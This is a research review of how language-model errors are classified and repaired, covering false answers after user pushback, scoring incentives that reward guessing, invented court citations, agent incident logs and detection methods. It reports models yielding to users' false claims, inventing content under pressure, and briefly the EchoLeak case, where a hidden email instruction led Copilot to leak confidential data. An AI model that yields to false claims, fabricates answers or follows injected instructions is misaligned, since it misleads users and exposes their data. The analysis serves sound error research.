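| The original question and its own correct answer | 32 |
| The original question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 |
| Nothing | 41 |

Llama still had the facts, since it gave nearly all of them once the argument was removed from its context. These errors therefore count as retrieval failures, but the usual remedy, a better cue, would not address their cause, which was a competing claim in the conversation.

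The result doesn't extend to models in general. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same experiment, the difference between full and neutral history was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. In the main study, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters accepted the false answer in 62 of 67 cases, almost as often as Llama, yet gave the right answer in all 62 when asked again in the same conversation. Six models that ran on other companies' servers accepted the false answer in a total of 87 cases. They answered 79 of these correctly with the conversation in view and 75 without it, so removing the conversation didn't help. Even the Llama figure is somewhat unstable. With the full conversation, Llama answered 16 of 46 cases correctly, but only 7 in an earlier run on the same cases under slightly different technical conditions.

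Acceptance also depends heavily on how the user words the challenge, so the 96% rate may not hold for other arguments. Dutta and colleagues wrote 12 other one-message challenges, which on average lowered acceptance by 13 to 29 percentage points compared with their standard one, depending on the model.

When models failed to answer correctly after the argument, they often expressed uncertainty instead of repeating the user's false claim. An earlier experiment with five models produced 126 replies with the full conversation included. Of these, 68 were correct, 20 repeated the false claim, and 36 abstained or hedged.

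In a further comparison relevant to source monitoring, Dutta and colleagues kept the false claims in the conversation but presented them as unverified quotations instead of assertions. The models then repeated the false answer in 13 of 167 cases, down from 70. Labelling where a claim came from, or how far to trust it, may protect a model much as good source judgement protects a person. But the label also works as a plain warning, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

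Erasing the conversation can make a model's final answers less accurate. Dutta and colleagues tested a policy of asking a model again in two fresh conversations whenever it changed its answer, and keeping the answer only if both agreed. False answers that persisted fell from 2 in 200 to none. But when the user's correction was right, correct final answers fell from 163 in 200 to zero, because the fresh conversations no longer contained the correction.

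None of this covers the second half of the human effect, in which people mistake their own inventions for things they saw, because the false answers in these conversations came from the user. For a closer parallel, researchers could make GPT-5.5 fill in the form about the unseen replies, respond with either "That's right" or "O.K.", and later ask what the replies had said and how it knew. People's memory of a film fades, which can make it harder to tell what they saw from what they invented. The model could still read the original post, so if it cited its own answers on the form as evidence, forgetting would not explain the mistake.

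### Why guessing pays

Language models often answer a question when they could say that they have no evidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute this to how developers train and test models. They argue that after pretraining, a model will state falsehoods wherever it can't tell them apart from facts. Later training should teach the model to admit when it can't tell, but most benchmarks give no credit for doing so. A model that guesses therefore scores higher than one that abstains, just as a student gains by answering every question on an exam.

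A hypothetical test of 100 questions shows the size of the incentive to guess. Suppose a model answers 60 correctly with full confidence, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 20% chance of being right. Guessing on those 40 would add, on average, 8 correct answers and 32 wrong ones.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if it guesses | Score if it abstains on the 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
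| None | 60 + 8 = 68 | 60 |
| A quarter of a point | 68 − 8 = 60 | 60 |
| One point | 68 − 32 = 36 | 60 |

In general, if a wrong answer costs *k* points and abstaining scores zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero when

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

A penalty of three points, for example, makes guessing worthwhile only above 75%, compared with 50% for a penalty of one point.

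The size of the penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores best. In Artificial Analysis' autumn 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also far more wrong ones. Fable scores higher when wrong answers carry no penalty, but Gemini overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about half a point per wrong answer. A developer that wants to top an accuracy ranking therefore has a reason to train its model to guess. Kalai and colleagues want the field to change how the dominant benchmarks are scored, since adding new tests for hallucination would leave that incentive in place.

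People who rate replies during training can create a similar incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a model may get more reward for making up a plausible answer than for responding "I don't know."

A penalty works only if the model's estimate of *p* is reasonably accurate. Cheang and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B assigned about the same probability to its associated errors, such as naming Chicago as Obama's birthplace, as to its correct answers. A rule that told the model to abstain below 50% would let many of those errors through. A penalty should therefore reduce blind guesses more than conflations.

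### A condition, not a mechanism

Pressure to answer is best treated as a performance shaping factor rather than a single mechanism of fabrication. In these experiments it seems to act like fatigue and fear, which Reason wrote make errors more likely but are neither necessary nor sufficient for them. Sonnet 4.6 invented public reactions in 98% of its prose answers, even though it had no required field to fill. Haiku 4.5 refused all 40 of the required forms, and DeepSeek-V3 declined 96% of the urgent requests for a pain score.

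The pressure to answer also doesn't explain which answer a model invents, though it made an answer more likely in each case. GPT-5.5's "mixed" is a safe default for public opinion, and GPT-5.2's pain score of 1 is the lowest on the scale. The score of 10 for "10 inches" looks like a misread cue.

A small extension of the scoring formula describes this. Suppose that declining isn't free but costs *d* points, because it breaks a form or annoys a doctor. Answering then scores higher than declining when

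*p* > (*k* − *d*) / (1 + *k*)

If a wrong answer loses one point and declining loses none, the threshold is 50%. If declining loses half a point, the threshold falls to 25%. If declining loses as much as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. GPT-5.5 behaved as if the required form had lowered its threshold to zero. Usman similarly suggests that developers train models to treat following a form as a firm rule and abstaining as only a preference, so models follow the form when the two conflict. This explanation is plausible but untested. Haiku's refusals show that a developer can produce a model with the opposite priorities, intentionally or not.

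The formula describes the model's behaviour, not what happens inside it. For instance, a required field might weaken the tendency to decline by default that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but nobody has yet looked for this effect.

A lower threshold for answering should produce more right answers as well as more wrong ones, as happened when Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 began to abstain less than its predecessor. Usman's posts and the pain transcripts had no right answer, so pressure could only do harm there. With ordinary factual questions, pressure could also help diagnose an error. If a model normally declines a question but answers correctly far more often than chance when forced to answer, the fact wasn't missing from its weights. If its forced answers are no better than chance, this suggests the fact is missing, though a retrieval failure is still possible.

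### Inventing, yielding and lying

The threshold doesn't explain the false corrections. Llama 3.2 3B was already answering correctly before the user objected, so the objection only changed which answer it gave. Pressure to agree is therefore a different condition from pressure to answer, and the pain scores suggest that models can be sensitive to one without the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently invented a score for the urgent doctor in 53% of trials, but in 10% when the user suggested a number. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 15% and 42%.

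The two conditions may also have different origins in training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) separates the explanation that benchmarks reward guessing from the explanation that human raters prefer replies that agree with them. A penalty for wrong answers would directly reduce the reward for guessing, but it would reduce yielding to users only if the test included users who argue.

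Psychologists draw a similar line between false details that other people suggest and false details that someone makes up. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2023), in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, find that both can lead to false memories, so the resulting memory doesn't reveal which of them caused it. The same is true of a model's false sentence. Removing the pressure is more informative:

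| Error | Where the false content comes from | What should happen without the pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Nothing in the weights or the context supports it | The model declines, or invents something else |
| Yielding | The user supplied it | The model returns to its earlier answer, right or wrong |
| Knowing falsehood | The model states what its own information contradicts | The model gives the true answer, but this looks the same as yielding |

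The first two can occur together. For example, when a user suggests a pain level of 8 and the model agrees, the number comes from the user, but the model also had no better answer of its own.

Lying is much harder to establish. In human studies, researchers can assume that people know they are guessing, because the instructions told them to guess. The closest case for a model may be GPT-5.5's support tickets, where a single reply called the customer frustrated and stated that no quote was available. The model had evidently detected that the call was missing. But there was some reason to expect frustration, and the sentiment field left no way to express doubt, so the answer may have been the model's best guess. The DeepSeek model that accepted 62 false answers and then gave 62 right ones comes closer in another respect, because it clearly contained the facts. Even there, the user's claim may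 have changed which answer the model computed as most likely, in which case the model didn't state anything it had marked as false. To call such an answer a lie, researchers would need evidence from the moment the model gave it, such as a probe that still detected the right answer inside the model while it wrote the wrong one.

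## Errors recorded in deployed systems

An experimenter can ask a model the same question again, but an investigator usually starts with a finished error and whatever records survive. Air accident investigators know this problem well, since the pilots may be dead. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, describe a way of sorting the causes, HFACS, which grew out of more than 300 naval aviation accidents. It follows Reason in tracing an accident back through four levels:

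1. Unsafe acts are what the crew did wrong. They include violations of the rules and three kinds of error: skill-based, decision and perceptual.
2. Preconditions are things like fatigue, illness or poor communication in the cockpit.
3. Unsafe supervision includes, for example, pairing two inexperienced pilots for a night flight in bad weather.
4. Organisational influences include cuts to the training budget.

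Skill-based errors roughly cover slips and lapses, and decision errors cover mistakes. Perceptual errors occur when what the pilot sees or feels is misleading, as when the brain fills in the gaps over dark terrain. One accident can have several codes. In 1972 an airliner crashed in the Everglades because its crew was busy with a burnt-out indicator light and didn't notice the plane was descending. This was a failure of both attention and coordination, because nobody had the job of watching the altitude.

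### Do the coders agree?

Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, had 125 trained coders sort 95 causes from real accident reports. On average, two coders chose the same level 85% of the time and the same one of 19 categories 69% of the time, just short of the 70% that Panko would accept in an exploratory study. Some of these matches happen by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for that:

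α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If all 19 categories are equally common, coders who guess will disagree about 95% of the time, so α = 1 − 0.31/0.95 = 0.67. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 and treat anything between 0.67 and 0.80 as tentative.

| What the coders had to choose | α |
| --- | --- |
| One of the four levels | 0.79 |
| One of the 19 categories | 0.67 |
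| "Failed to correct a known problem" | 0.82 |
| Perceptual error | 0.72 |
| Skill-based error | 0.56 |
| Decision error | 0.46 |

Decision errors had the lowest agreement of all 19 categories, and agreement on skill-based errors was also among the lowest. For one cause, 66% of coders chose decision error and 31% chose skill-based error. So even trained people with a written description often disagree about whether someone made a slip or a mistake.

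Ergai's coders also had an easier task than investigators, who must find the causes before sorting them. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* reports low agreement on categories among both air traffic controllers and human factors specialists. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected that five of the six papers that specifically tested agreement found HFACS unreliable, and that some overall figures were high only because coders agreed about codes that obviously didn't apply. Shappell replied that the military version had added 147 finer codes. He helped create HFACS, so he has a stake, but Ergai's figures do show agreement falling as the categories get finer. His reply doesn't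 explain disagreement over slips and mistakes, though, because the original system already separates them.

### An investigator's list for AI agents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this approach to agents. They look for three kinds of cause:

- System factors are the same every time the agent runs. They include the training data, the training method, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools.
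- Contextual factors belong to the occasion, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with false information.
- Cognitive errors are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action.

Suppose a coding agent has to add payments to a website. It makes an observation error if it overlooks existing code that does part of the job, and an understanding error if it doesn't realise that a subscription means charging the customer repeatedly. It makes a decision error if it builds its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists, and an action error if it leaves out the code that handles failed payments.

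Ezell and colleagues stress that these terms describe observable flaws and don't imply a human-like mind. They also say that cognitive errors arise from the system and the context, so in Hollnagel's terms these errors are closer to phenotypes than genotypes. They didn't test whether investigators would agree on the codes.

To choose between the codes, an investigator would need a lot of information:

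- everything the model read, including standing instructions, web pages and tool results;
- its written reasoning, replies and actions, with times;
- the exact model version, the randomness settings and a history of recent changes;
- the state of each tool and any errors it returned.

The written reasoning helps identify all three kinds of cause, though it may not match the computation behind the answer. Public databases rarely hold any of this evidence. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on news articles, and developers have little reason to publish logs, which contain private conversations and trade secrets. The logs may also be deleted. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' conversations for 30 days by default, and kept nothing under its agreements with some customers.

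In the EchoLeak vulnerability, a hidden instruction in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. The error can't be classified from the public accounts, which don't show whether the model failed to recognise the instruction as malicious (an understanding error) or recognised it and followed it anyway (a decision error). Better recognition would help only in the first case.

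### An error message becomes a news report

An operator who keeps complete logs can do much better. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant agent with about 40 scheduled jobs, which ran mainly on a Qwen model. All went unnoticed for a time while automatic checks reported that everything was fine. Eight came from a missed operating step or a diagnostic tool that itself failed, five from error reports that other code suppressed or stripped of detail, four from wrong assumptions in the design, and one from a quirk of the operating system. In the other four, the system produced a plausible but false message from bad input.

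One of these began with a single malformed character:

1. Every night, a model read about 290 notes and extracted "signals" from them, which a further call to a model then combined.
2. The malformed character cut a request short, and the server answered "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function wrote this message to the program's ordinary output instead of its error channel. Another part of the program saved it as if it were the extracted signals.
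4. The next call asked the model to find connections between the signals. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models.
5. The system sent this to the user as a routine digest.

There was no such crisis. The human schemes disagree about what kind of error the model made:

| Scheme | Best fit | What remains doubtful |
| --- | --- | --- |
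| Reason | Mistake: the model did the task, but on a wrong reading of the input | Whether it applied a bad rule or lacked knowledge |
| HFACS | Perceptual error, with faulty technology as a precondition | The text itself was perfectly legible, so this may be a decision error |
| Ezell and colleagues | Understanding error, with faulty scaffolding | It may be an observation error if the model never registered that these were error messages |
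| Source monitoring | Source error: a message about the system's own request became news about the world | Whether the model had any cue to where the text came from |
| Encoding and retrieval | No fit | Nobody asked for a stored fact |
| Clinical confabulation | Provoked: a request prompted false content with no intent to deceive | There was no gap in memory to fill |

The model fabricated the crisis, but something in the context did suggest trouble, so the error resembles the pain score of 10 for "10 inches". Pressure to report something may also have contributed, since the model was prompted for signals, much as Usman's required forms called for themes. Wu doesn't say whether the model was free to report that there were none.

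These classifications suggest different repairs: a rule about error messages, a check on the input, or a label saying where the text came from. Someone could test the classifications with Wu's logs by rerunning the last step, once with the messages marked as errors from the agent's own software and once with permission to report nothing. The result would favour a source error if only the marking stopped the invention, and pressure if only the permission did.

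The most important repair, according to Wu, was a change to the logging function that sent its messages to the error channel. That function contains a human-style error as well, and it is just as hard to classify. If the programmer meant to use the error channel and forgot, it was a lapse. If the programmer thought ordinary output would do, it was a mistake. The code is the same in both cases. (Claude helped to write the software, so the programmer may not have been a person.)

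Another of the four cases involves source monitoring. The system had stored an automatic alert in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. Thirty-six minutes later the user asked an unrelated question, and the model replied with instructions for changing the computer's security settings. A program that looks up who wrote a statement would not have helped, because the chat history listed the wrong author. A third case shows that not every fabrication in an AI system comes from a model. The call to the model had failed, and an ordinary program filled in the missing response with leftover headings.

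Wu first sorted the failures by where they occurred, but the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs, so Wu sorted them by mechanism instead, which seems to have been useful. The existing checks could not have fully caught any of the first 15 failures in advance, but the checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. Wu and Claude made all these judgements without independent coders, and a single system can't show how common such failures are elsewhere.

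### What readers notice

People discovered about 70% of Wu's failures by reading the agent's messages and noticing something odd. But readers also miss many errors, as Martin-Boyle and colleagues found when they tested Mixtral, a small open model, connected to a program that searched scientists' papers. Experts and a developer labelled errors in 68 answers and came up with 49 labels, only 20 of which both sides had used. After the team merged the labels into its scheme, ten more scientists read answers about their own papers, first freely and then with a checklist. Without the checklist, all ten noticed misinterpretations, but only one noticed an invented detail in a citation, because the scientist's own name was wrong. With the checklist, eight found such details. A record of complaints would therefore have made invented citation details look much rarer than they were.

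Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose an open system so that they could tell whether an error came from the search, the weights or faulty reasoning. In one case, the model expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", then explained the wrong physics. A common phrase seems to have displaced a rare one, even though its initials don't match the abbreviation. Checking whether the search had returned a passage that spelled out the term would show whether the model failed to use its context or had only its weights to draw on.

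### Two hundred and thirty-four corrections

Newspaper corrections provide a baseline of human errors. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei into 11 categories. They looked for the same categories in 245 false answers that models had given to general questions and 375 false numerical answers that researchers had deliberately induced.

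| Error | Newspaper corrections | Model answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong name, such as "Washington State" for "Oregon State" | 57 | Common |
| Wrong number with the right number of digits | 29 | Most of the numerical errors |
| Wrong character with the same sound | 23 | One case across these three rows |
| Wrong number of digits, such as 2 tons for 20,000 | 15 | |
| Wrong unit or period, such as barrel for gallon | 11 | |

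The other corrections concerned dates (24), synonyms (18), opposites (14), other single words (9), grammar (4) and longer phrases (30).

The wrong characters are a rare case where the output shows how the error happened. Japanese writers type the sound of a word and pick the characters from a list, so a surname with the right sound and the wrong character is almost certainly a slip. Models don't write this way, which explains why they hardly ever make this error. The lack of wrong units is weaker evidence, because there are many more chances to confuse barrels and gallons in an article about company results than in a trivia question.

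People and models both replace names with others of the same kind, but the wrong name alone doesn't show what caused the error, as with "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace. The published corrections also leave out errors that editors caught before printing. Allwood found with students' mathematics that the errors left after checking can be unrepresentative of all the errors people make.

### Court cases that don't exist

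Courts have produced an unusually detailed record of models' false statements, because the opposing side has a reason to check them. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which someone relied on invented material, usually a citation. By 10 October 2026 there were 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations and used such filings to define five types of error. The last column below gives causes that would fit each type, not causes that anyone has established:

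| What is wrong | Example | Possible causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The case doesn't exist | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" | A model invented it, or a person garbled a real citation |
| The name and the reference number belong to different cases | A Pennsylvania case with the number of a New York one | A model conflated two cases or invented a number that happened to be in use, or a person copied the wrong line |
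| The page is wrong | Page 511 for page 514 | A model guessed the page, or a person mistyped it |
| The quotation isn't in the decision | A line attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* | A model reconstructed the wording, or a person paraphrased and left the quotation marks in |
| The case doesn't support the point | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited on a question it doesn't address | A model confused it with another case, or a lawyer overstated it |

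The filing alone may not show that a model was involved. Liu and colleagues' checking software found more than ten citation errors in briefs from before 2022, when lawyers did not yet have chatbots. Charlotin often lists the AI tool as "implied" or "unidentified", and Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found no specific model named in most incidents. Without the model and the prompt, nobody can repeat the query to see whether the model gives the right case.

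It can also be hard to tell whether a citation is false. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 genuine citations that a search of CourtListener, a free legal database, didn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly labeled 66% of them as invented, and GPT-5 did so for 25%. Someone without a subscription to a commercial database could easily make the same error.

A court's inquiry into an error can change how the error is classified. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a brief with seven false or misrepresented quotations. A law clerk had already caught invented quotations in a draft, and the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. None of this history was visible in the brief. An analyst using HFACS would code both the lawyer's failure to check and the model's invention, and avoiding either could have prevented the harm.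 The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course.

### Rising counts and falling error rates

The number of court cases doesn't show how often models invent citations, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. To measure the rate, Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had been the free default in ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Court cases rose steeply over the same period, even though the later models all had far lower rates than the early ones. More people were using the models, and more judges and opponents were probably checking citations.

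Even a low error rate per citation can make a brief likely to contain a false one. If a brief has ten citations and each has a 6.57% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false citation is 1 − 0.9343¹⁰, or about 49%. At 1.23% per citation, it is about 12%. Liu and colleagues also found that newer models cite more cases per document, which raises the risk further. Their test counted only nonexistent cases and mismatched names, so misquotations and misrepresentations would add to these figures.

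Records are better than experiments at showing consequences. A test of recall counts a wrong birthplace and an invented precedent equally, but in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the invented precedents cost the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Records can also show which people and programs passed an error on, but not whether the model had stored the right fact.

An investigator could find out by rerunning the same model with the saved context and applying the behavioural tests for retrieval failure, but only while the logs and the model still exist. Wu's longest-running failure, in a backup job, lasted 60 days, twice as long as Anthropic kept business customers' conversations by default in 2025.

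## Whether different errors respond to different fixes

A researcher who can rerun a model can also try fixes on it to see whether an error's label predicts which fix works. The most direct test so far is *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026). The researchers sorted errors by rewording the questions, then measured how well existing methods detected and corrected each kind.

### Ten ways to ask a question

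The test starts with a question that a model has answered wrongly. The researchers ask it again in up to 30 wordings that mean the same and add no hints, with several instructions about the form of the answer and different amounts of randomness. The results decide the label:

- If the model gives the right answer at least once, the error is a semantic illusion.
- If it never gives the right answer and never voices doubt, the error is a confabulation.
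- If it never gives the right answer but says at least once that it doesn't know or isn't sure, the label is expressed uncertainty.

The researchers use "hallucination" in its strict sense, which here covers only semantic illusions and confabulations. Their use of "confabulation" differs from the medical one.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from a 1981 experiment with people. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah's ark. The comparison with models is loose, since the Moses question contains a false statement that people overlook, while ordinary trivia questions don't. In both cases, though, a semantic illusion is roughly a failure to retrieve something the person or model knows, and rewording the question can correct it.

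Labels based on about ten wordings are fairly stable. They agreed with the labels from all 30 at a kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Testing more wordings can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, because one right answer is enough to make the error a semantic illusion. The researchers therefore treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on the knowledge that rewording can't retrieve.

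The labels can be wrong in both directions. If a model has not learned a fact but has a 2% chance of guessing it on each try, it has an 18% chance of guessing right at least once in ten tries, which would make the error look like a semantic illusion. Real semantic illusions can also be missed, because a typical one in this study was answered correctly in only 13% to 17% of wordings. At 15%, and with independent tries, about a fifth of such cases would get no correct answer in ten wordings.

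Rewording is also a weak way to look for stored facts. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, surrounding text helped models recall facts, but rewording on average did not. An error may therefore be misclassified as a confabulation when it is a persistent conflation, or when the model has stored the fact but needs surrounding text to recall it.

An engineer also needs to know the right answer to apply the labels, so the test can sort errors on a benchmark but not in a live conversation. If the model gives ten different answers to ten wordings of a question in a conversation, the engineer can tell only that it is unreliable on that question, not which answer to trust.

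### Fourteen methods on two models

The researchers applied the test to two small, older open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The models had to answer trivia questions (TriviaQA) and short factual questions (SimpleQA) from memory. The researchers then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations and asked the methods' authors to help check that the implementations were faithful.

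They labelled the errors twice. The first time, every instruction simply asked for an answer. The second time, they added an instruction that let the model say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table shows the percentage of errors with each label:

| Label | Answer-only instructions | With permission to say "I don't know" added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic illusion | 62 | 64 |
| Confabulation | 36 | 4 |
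| Expressed uncertainty | 2 | 32 |

Allowing the model to express doubt changed the label on most of the confabulations, much as an escape option in a form stopped some models from inventing an entry. Confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, though this drop doesn't measure a change in false answers, because one admission of doubt in any of the tries is enough to change the label. The model may still answer the original question confidently and wrongly. But the result suggests that a developer could get the model to voice doubt in most of these cases just by allowing it.

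Seven of the methods look for uncertainty, for example in the model's wording, its internal activations or disagreements between repeated answers. With answer-only instructions, they corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations. The figures were similar under the second labelling (30.4% and 2.2%). The three methods that bring in external knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. No other group corrected nearly as many, though methods that act on internal activations corrected a few.

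A single average can hide this gap completely. Suppose two methods are applied to a set of errors in the proportions shown in the first column above, and both detect every error. One corrects semantic illusions and confabulations at the rates just given for uncertainty-based methods. The other corrects each type at an invented rate of 20%. Neither corrects any errors labelled as expressed uncertainty.

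| | Uncertainty-based method | Invented method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 62 semantic illusions | 18.3 corrected | 12.4 corrected |
| 36 confabulations | 1.4 corrected | 7.2 corrected |
| 2 cases of expressed uncertainty | 0 corrected | 0 corrected |
| All 100 errors | 19.7 corrected | 19.6 corrected |

On questions about obscure facts, where perhaps 80 of 100 errors are confabulations and 20 are semantic illusions, the uncertainty-based method would correct 9 errors and the invented method would correct 20. A developer who looked only at the averages would see no reason to prefer either method.

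Average scores for detection can mislead in a similar way. The uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest error scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, so a detector can look good by flagging cases in which the model would express doubt anyway. The detectors missed half of the few confabulations that remained after the models had permission to express doubt. But the individual methods differed widely. Signals from internal activations worked better for confabulations than signals in the text, which makes sense because a confident false answer contains no words of doubt.

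### Do the labels guarantee the result?

Confabulations are by definition errors that survive rewording, so one objection to this comparison is that a repair that rewords the question is bound to fail on them. The researchers reply that they used the new wordings only to assign the labels, and that they gave the repair methods the original question without the labels. The gap also appeared for methods that don't reword the question, including some that alter the model's internal computation.

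This reply deals with only part of the problem, because the label also depends on how easily the right answer comes up when something about the question changes. A repair that did nothing but disturb the model a little might correct around 15% of semantic illusions, since a random rewording gets a typical one right about that often. That figure is a rough median, and the average may be higher. The same repair would correct almost no confabulations. The real methods did better than 15% on semantic illusions, but more than half of the 26-point gap could come from the way the labels work. Researchers could measure this effect by adding an irrelevant sentence to each question and counting how many errors of each kind disappear.

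The results for external knowledge also complicate the idea that each error has its own remedy. In this study, supplying facts helped semantic illusions even more than confabulations, although it should help confabulations most if they come from missing facts. When the researchers grouped methods by the stage at which they intervene, external knowledge worked best for both kinds of error. In a separate grouping, methods that account for how answers vary between wordings corrected the most semantic illusions and almost no confabulations.

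The label may therefore be most useful for saving money. Rewording a question costs little, while searching for documents takes time and can bring in unhelpful text. A developer who finds that rewording corrects many of a model's errors may not need a search for those questions. Of 31 earlier papers followed in detail in the study, about 14 concluded that models needed new knowledge, and about ten of those had not tested whether changing the prompt would correct the errors. Yet of 24 people surveyed who had written papers on hallucination, 19 chose the difference between lacking a fact and misapplying it as one of the most important distinctions.

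### Errors despite knowledge

The idea of testing repairs on these two kinds of error is older. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, introduced the labels HK+ for a hallucination despite knowledge and HK− for one caused by missing knowledge. They use "hallucination" for any wrong answer. Their procedure, applied to small Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, has three steps:

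1. Ask a trivia question six times, once with the most probable tokens and five times with some randomness.
2. If all six answers are wrong, label the error HK−. If all six are right, conclude that the model knows the fact. Leave out everything in between.
3. Ask about the known facts again in a different setting. If the model now answers wrongly, label the error HK+.

The settings ranged from mild to misleading. One prompt told the model to be accurate, and another described a weak student called Bob who only needed to pass a test. The most misleading setting began with three questions paired with false answers. Across the settings, the models got wrong 4% to 24% of the facts they knew. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B at first correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but said "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and accurate.

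Simhi and colleagues then tried adding an instruction to be entirely factual, whatever was wrong with the text. This simple fix corrected between 9% and 51% of HK+ errors, depending on the model and setting, but only 1% to 3% of HK− errors. They attribute the few HK− corrections to labelling mistakes.

The content of the instruction may matter less than it seems. In the mildest setting, the HK+ errors appeared after the model had been told to be factual and precise, which is nearly the same instruction as the repair. Adding another such instruction still corrected 17% to 34% of them. The model usually knew these answers, so almost any change to the prompt may have been enough to recover some of them. The objection about labels therefore applies here too, perhaps more strongly, because an HK+ error is a wrong answer from a model that had just been right six times out of six.

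In a follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tried to correct errors without changing the prompt. They steered the models' internal activations away from the average for wrong answers and towards the average for correct ones. Steering doesn't supply any facts, so it should mainly help when the model already has them. It corrected 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and 5% to 7% of HK− errors. So the distinction also matters for a repair that doesn't change the prompt, although the gap was much smaller than with the extra instruction.

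The study also separates errors by how certain the model is. Some repairs that worked well on average did disproportionately badly when the model was certain of a wrong answer despite having the right one. We would expect this of a method that steps in only when it detects doubt. A probe trained specifically on these confident errors did only 1% to 5% better than general methods.

Developers need to diagnose each model separately, because the models made different errors even on facts that they all knew. The overlap between two models' HK+ errors was only 0.09 to 0.16, on a scale where 1 would mean identical sets. In the 2024 experiments, a probe sorted answers into HK+, HK− and correct with 50% to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. That is too unreliable for choosing a fix for each answer, but unlike rewording, a trained probe can be used without knowing the right answer.

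### Repairs that make other errors worse

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, examine a different problem, whether a repair for one kind of error causes others. Their benchmark has 9,448 items in four groups:

- Knowledge errors are false or outdated information in the weights, including confusion between people or things with the same name.
- Missing knowledge covers news from after most of the models' training, private information and invented things.
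- Reasoning errors occur when the model has the facts it needs but combines them wrongly.
- Instruction-following errors break an explicit requirement, such as a word limit or a language.

Wu and colleagues tested 24 models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which their developers have since replaced, had nearly the same average error rates (13.9% and 14.3%). But Gemini's error rate for missing knowledge was twice as high as Claude's (12.8% compared with 6.4%), while Claude broke instructions more often (15.8% compared with 10.9%).

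They tried the repairs on only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They varied the number of worked examples in the prompt, switched to the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions, and separately trained the model on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives error rates in percent:

| Type of question | Original model, one example | Three examples | Instruction-trained version | Trained on mathematical reasoning |
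| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge errors | 43.2 | 43.0 | 38.6 | 67.0 |
| Missing knowledge | 12.0 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 29.6 |
| Instruction following | 35.3 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 95.0 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 89.1 |

Training on mathematical reasoning reduced the mathematics error rate by 5.9 points but raised the other error rates by about 18 to 27 points. A developer who mistook a knowledge problem for a reasoning problem and used this training would have made the model much worse. Extra examples barely changed the error rates. Instruction training helped most with knowledge errors, which it reduced by less than five points.

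This is a clear example of a harmful repair, but it doesn't show that reasoning training generally damages knowledge. Training a small model on one narrow kind of text can disrupt many of its abilities, whatever the text is about. A useful control would be to train the same model on an equal amount of text without reasoning. Models whose developers trained them to think recalled more of the facts they had stored, the opposite of what one would expect from this table.

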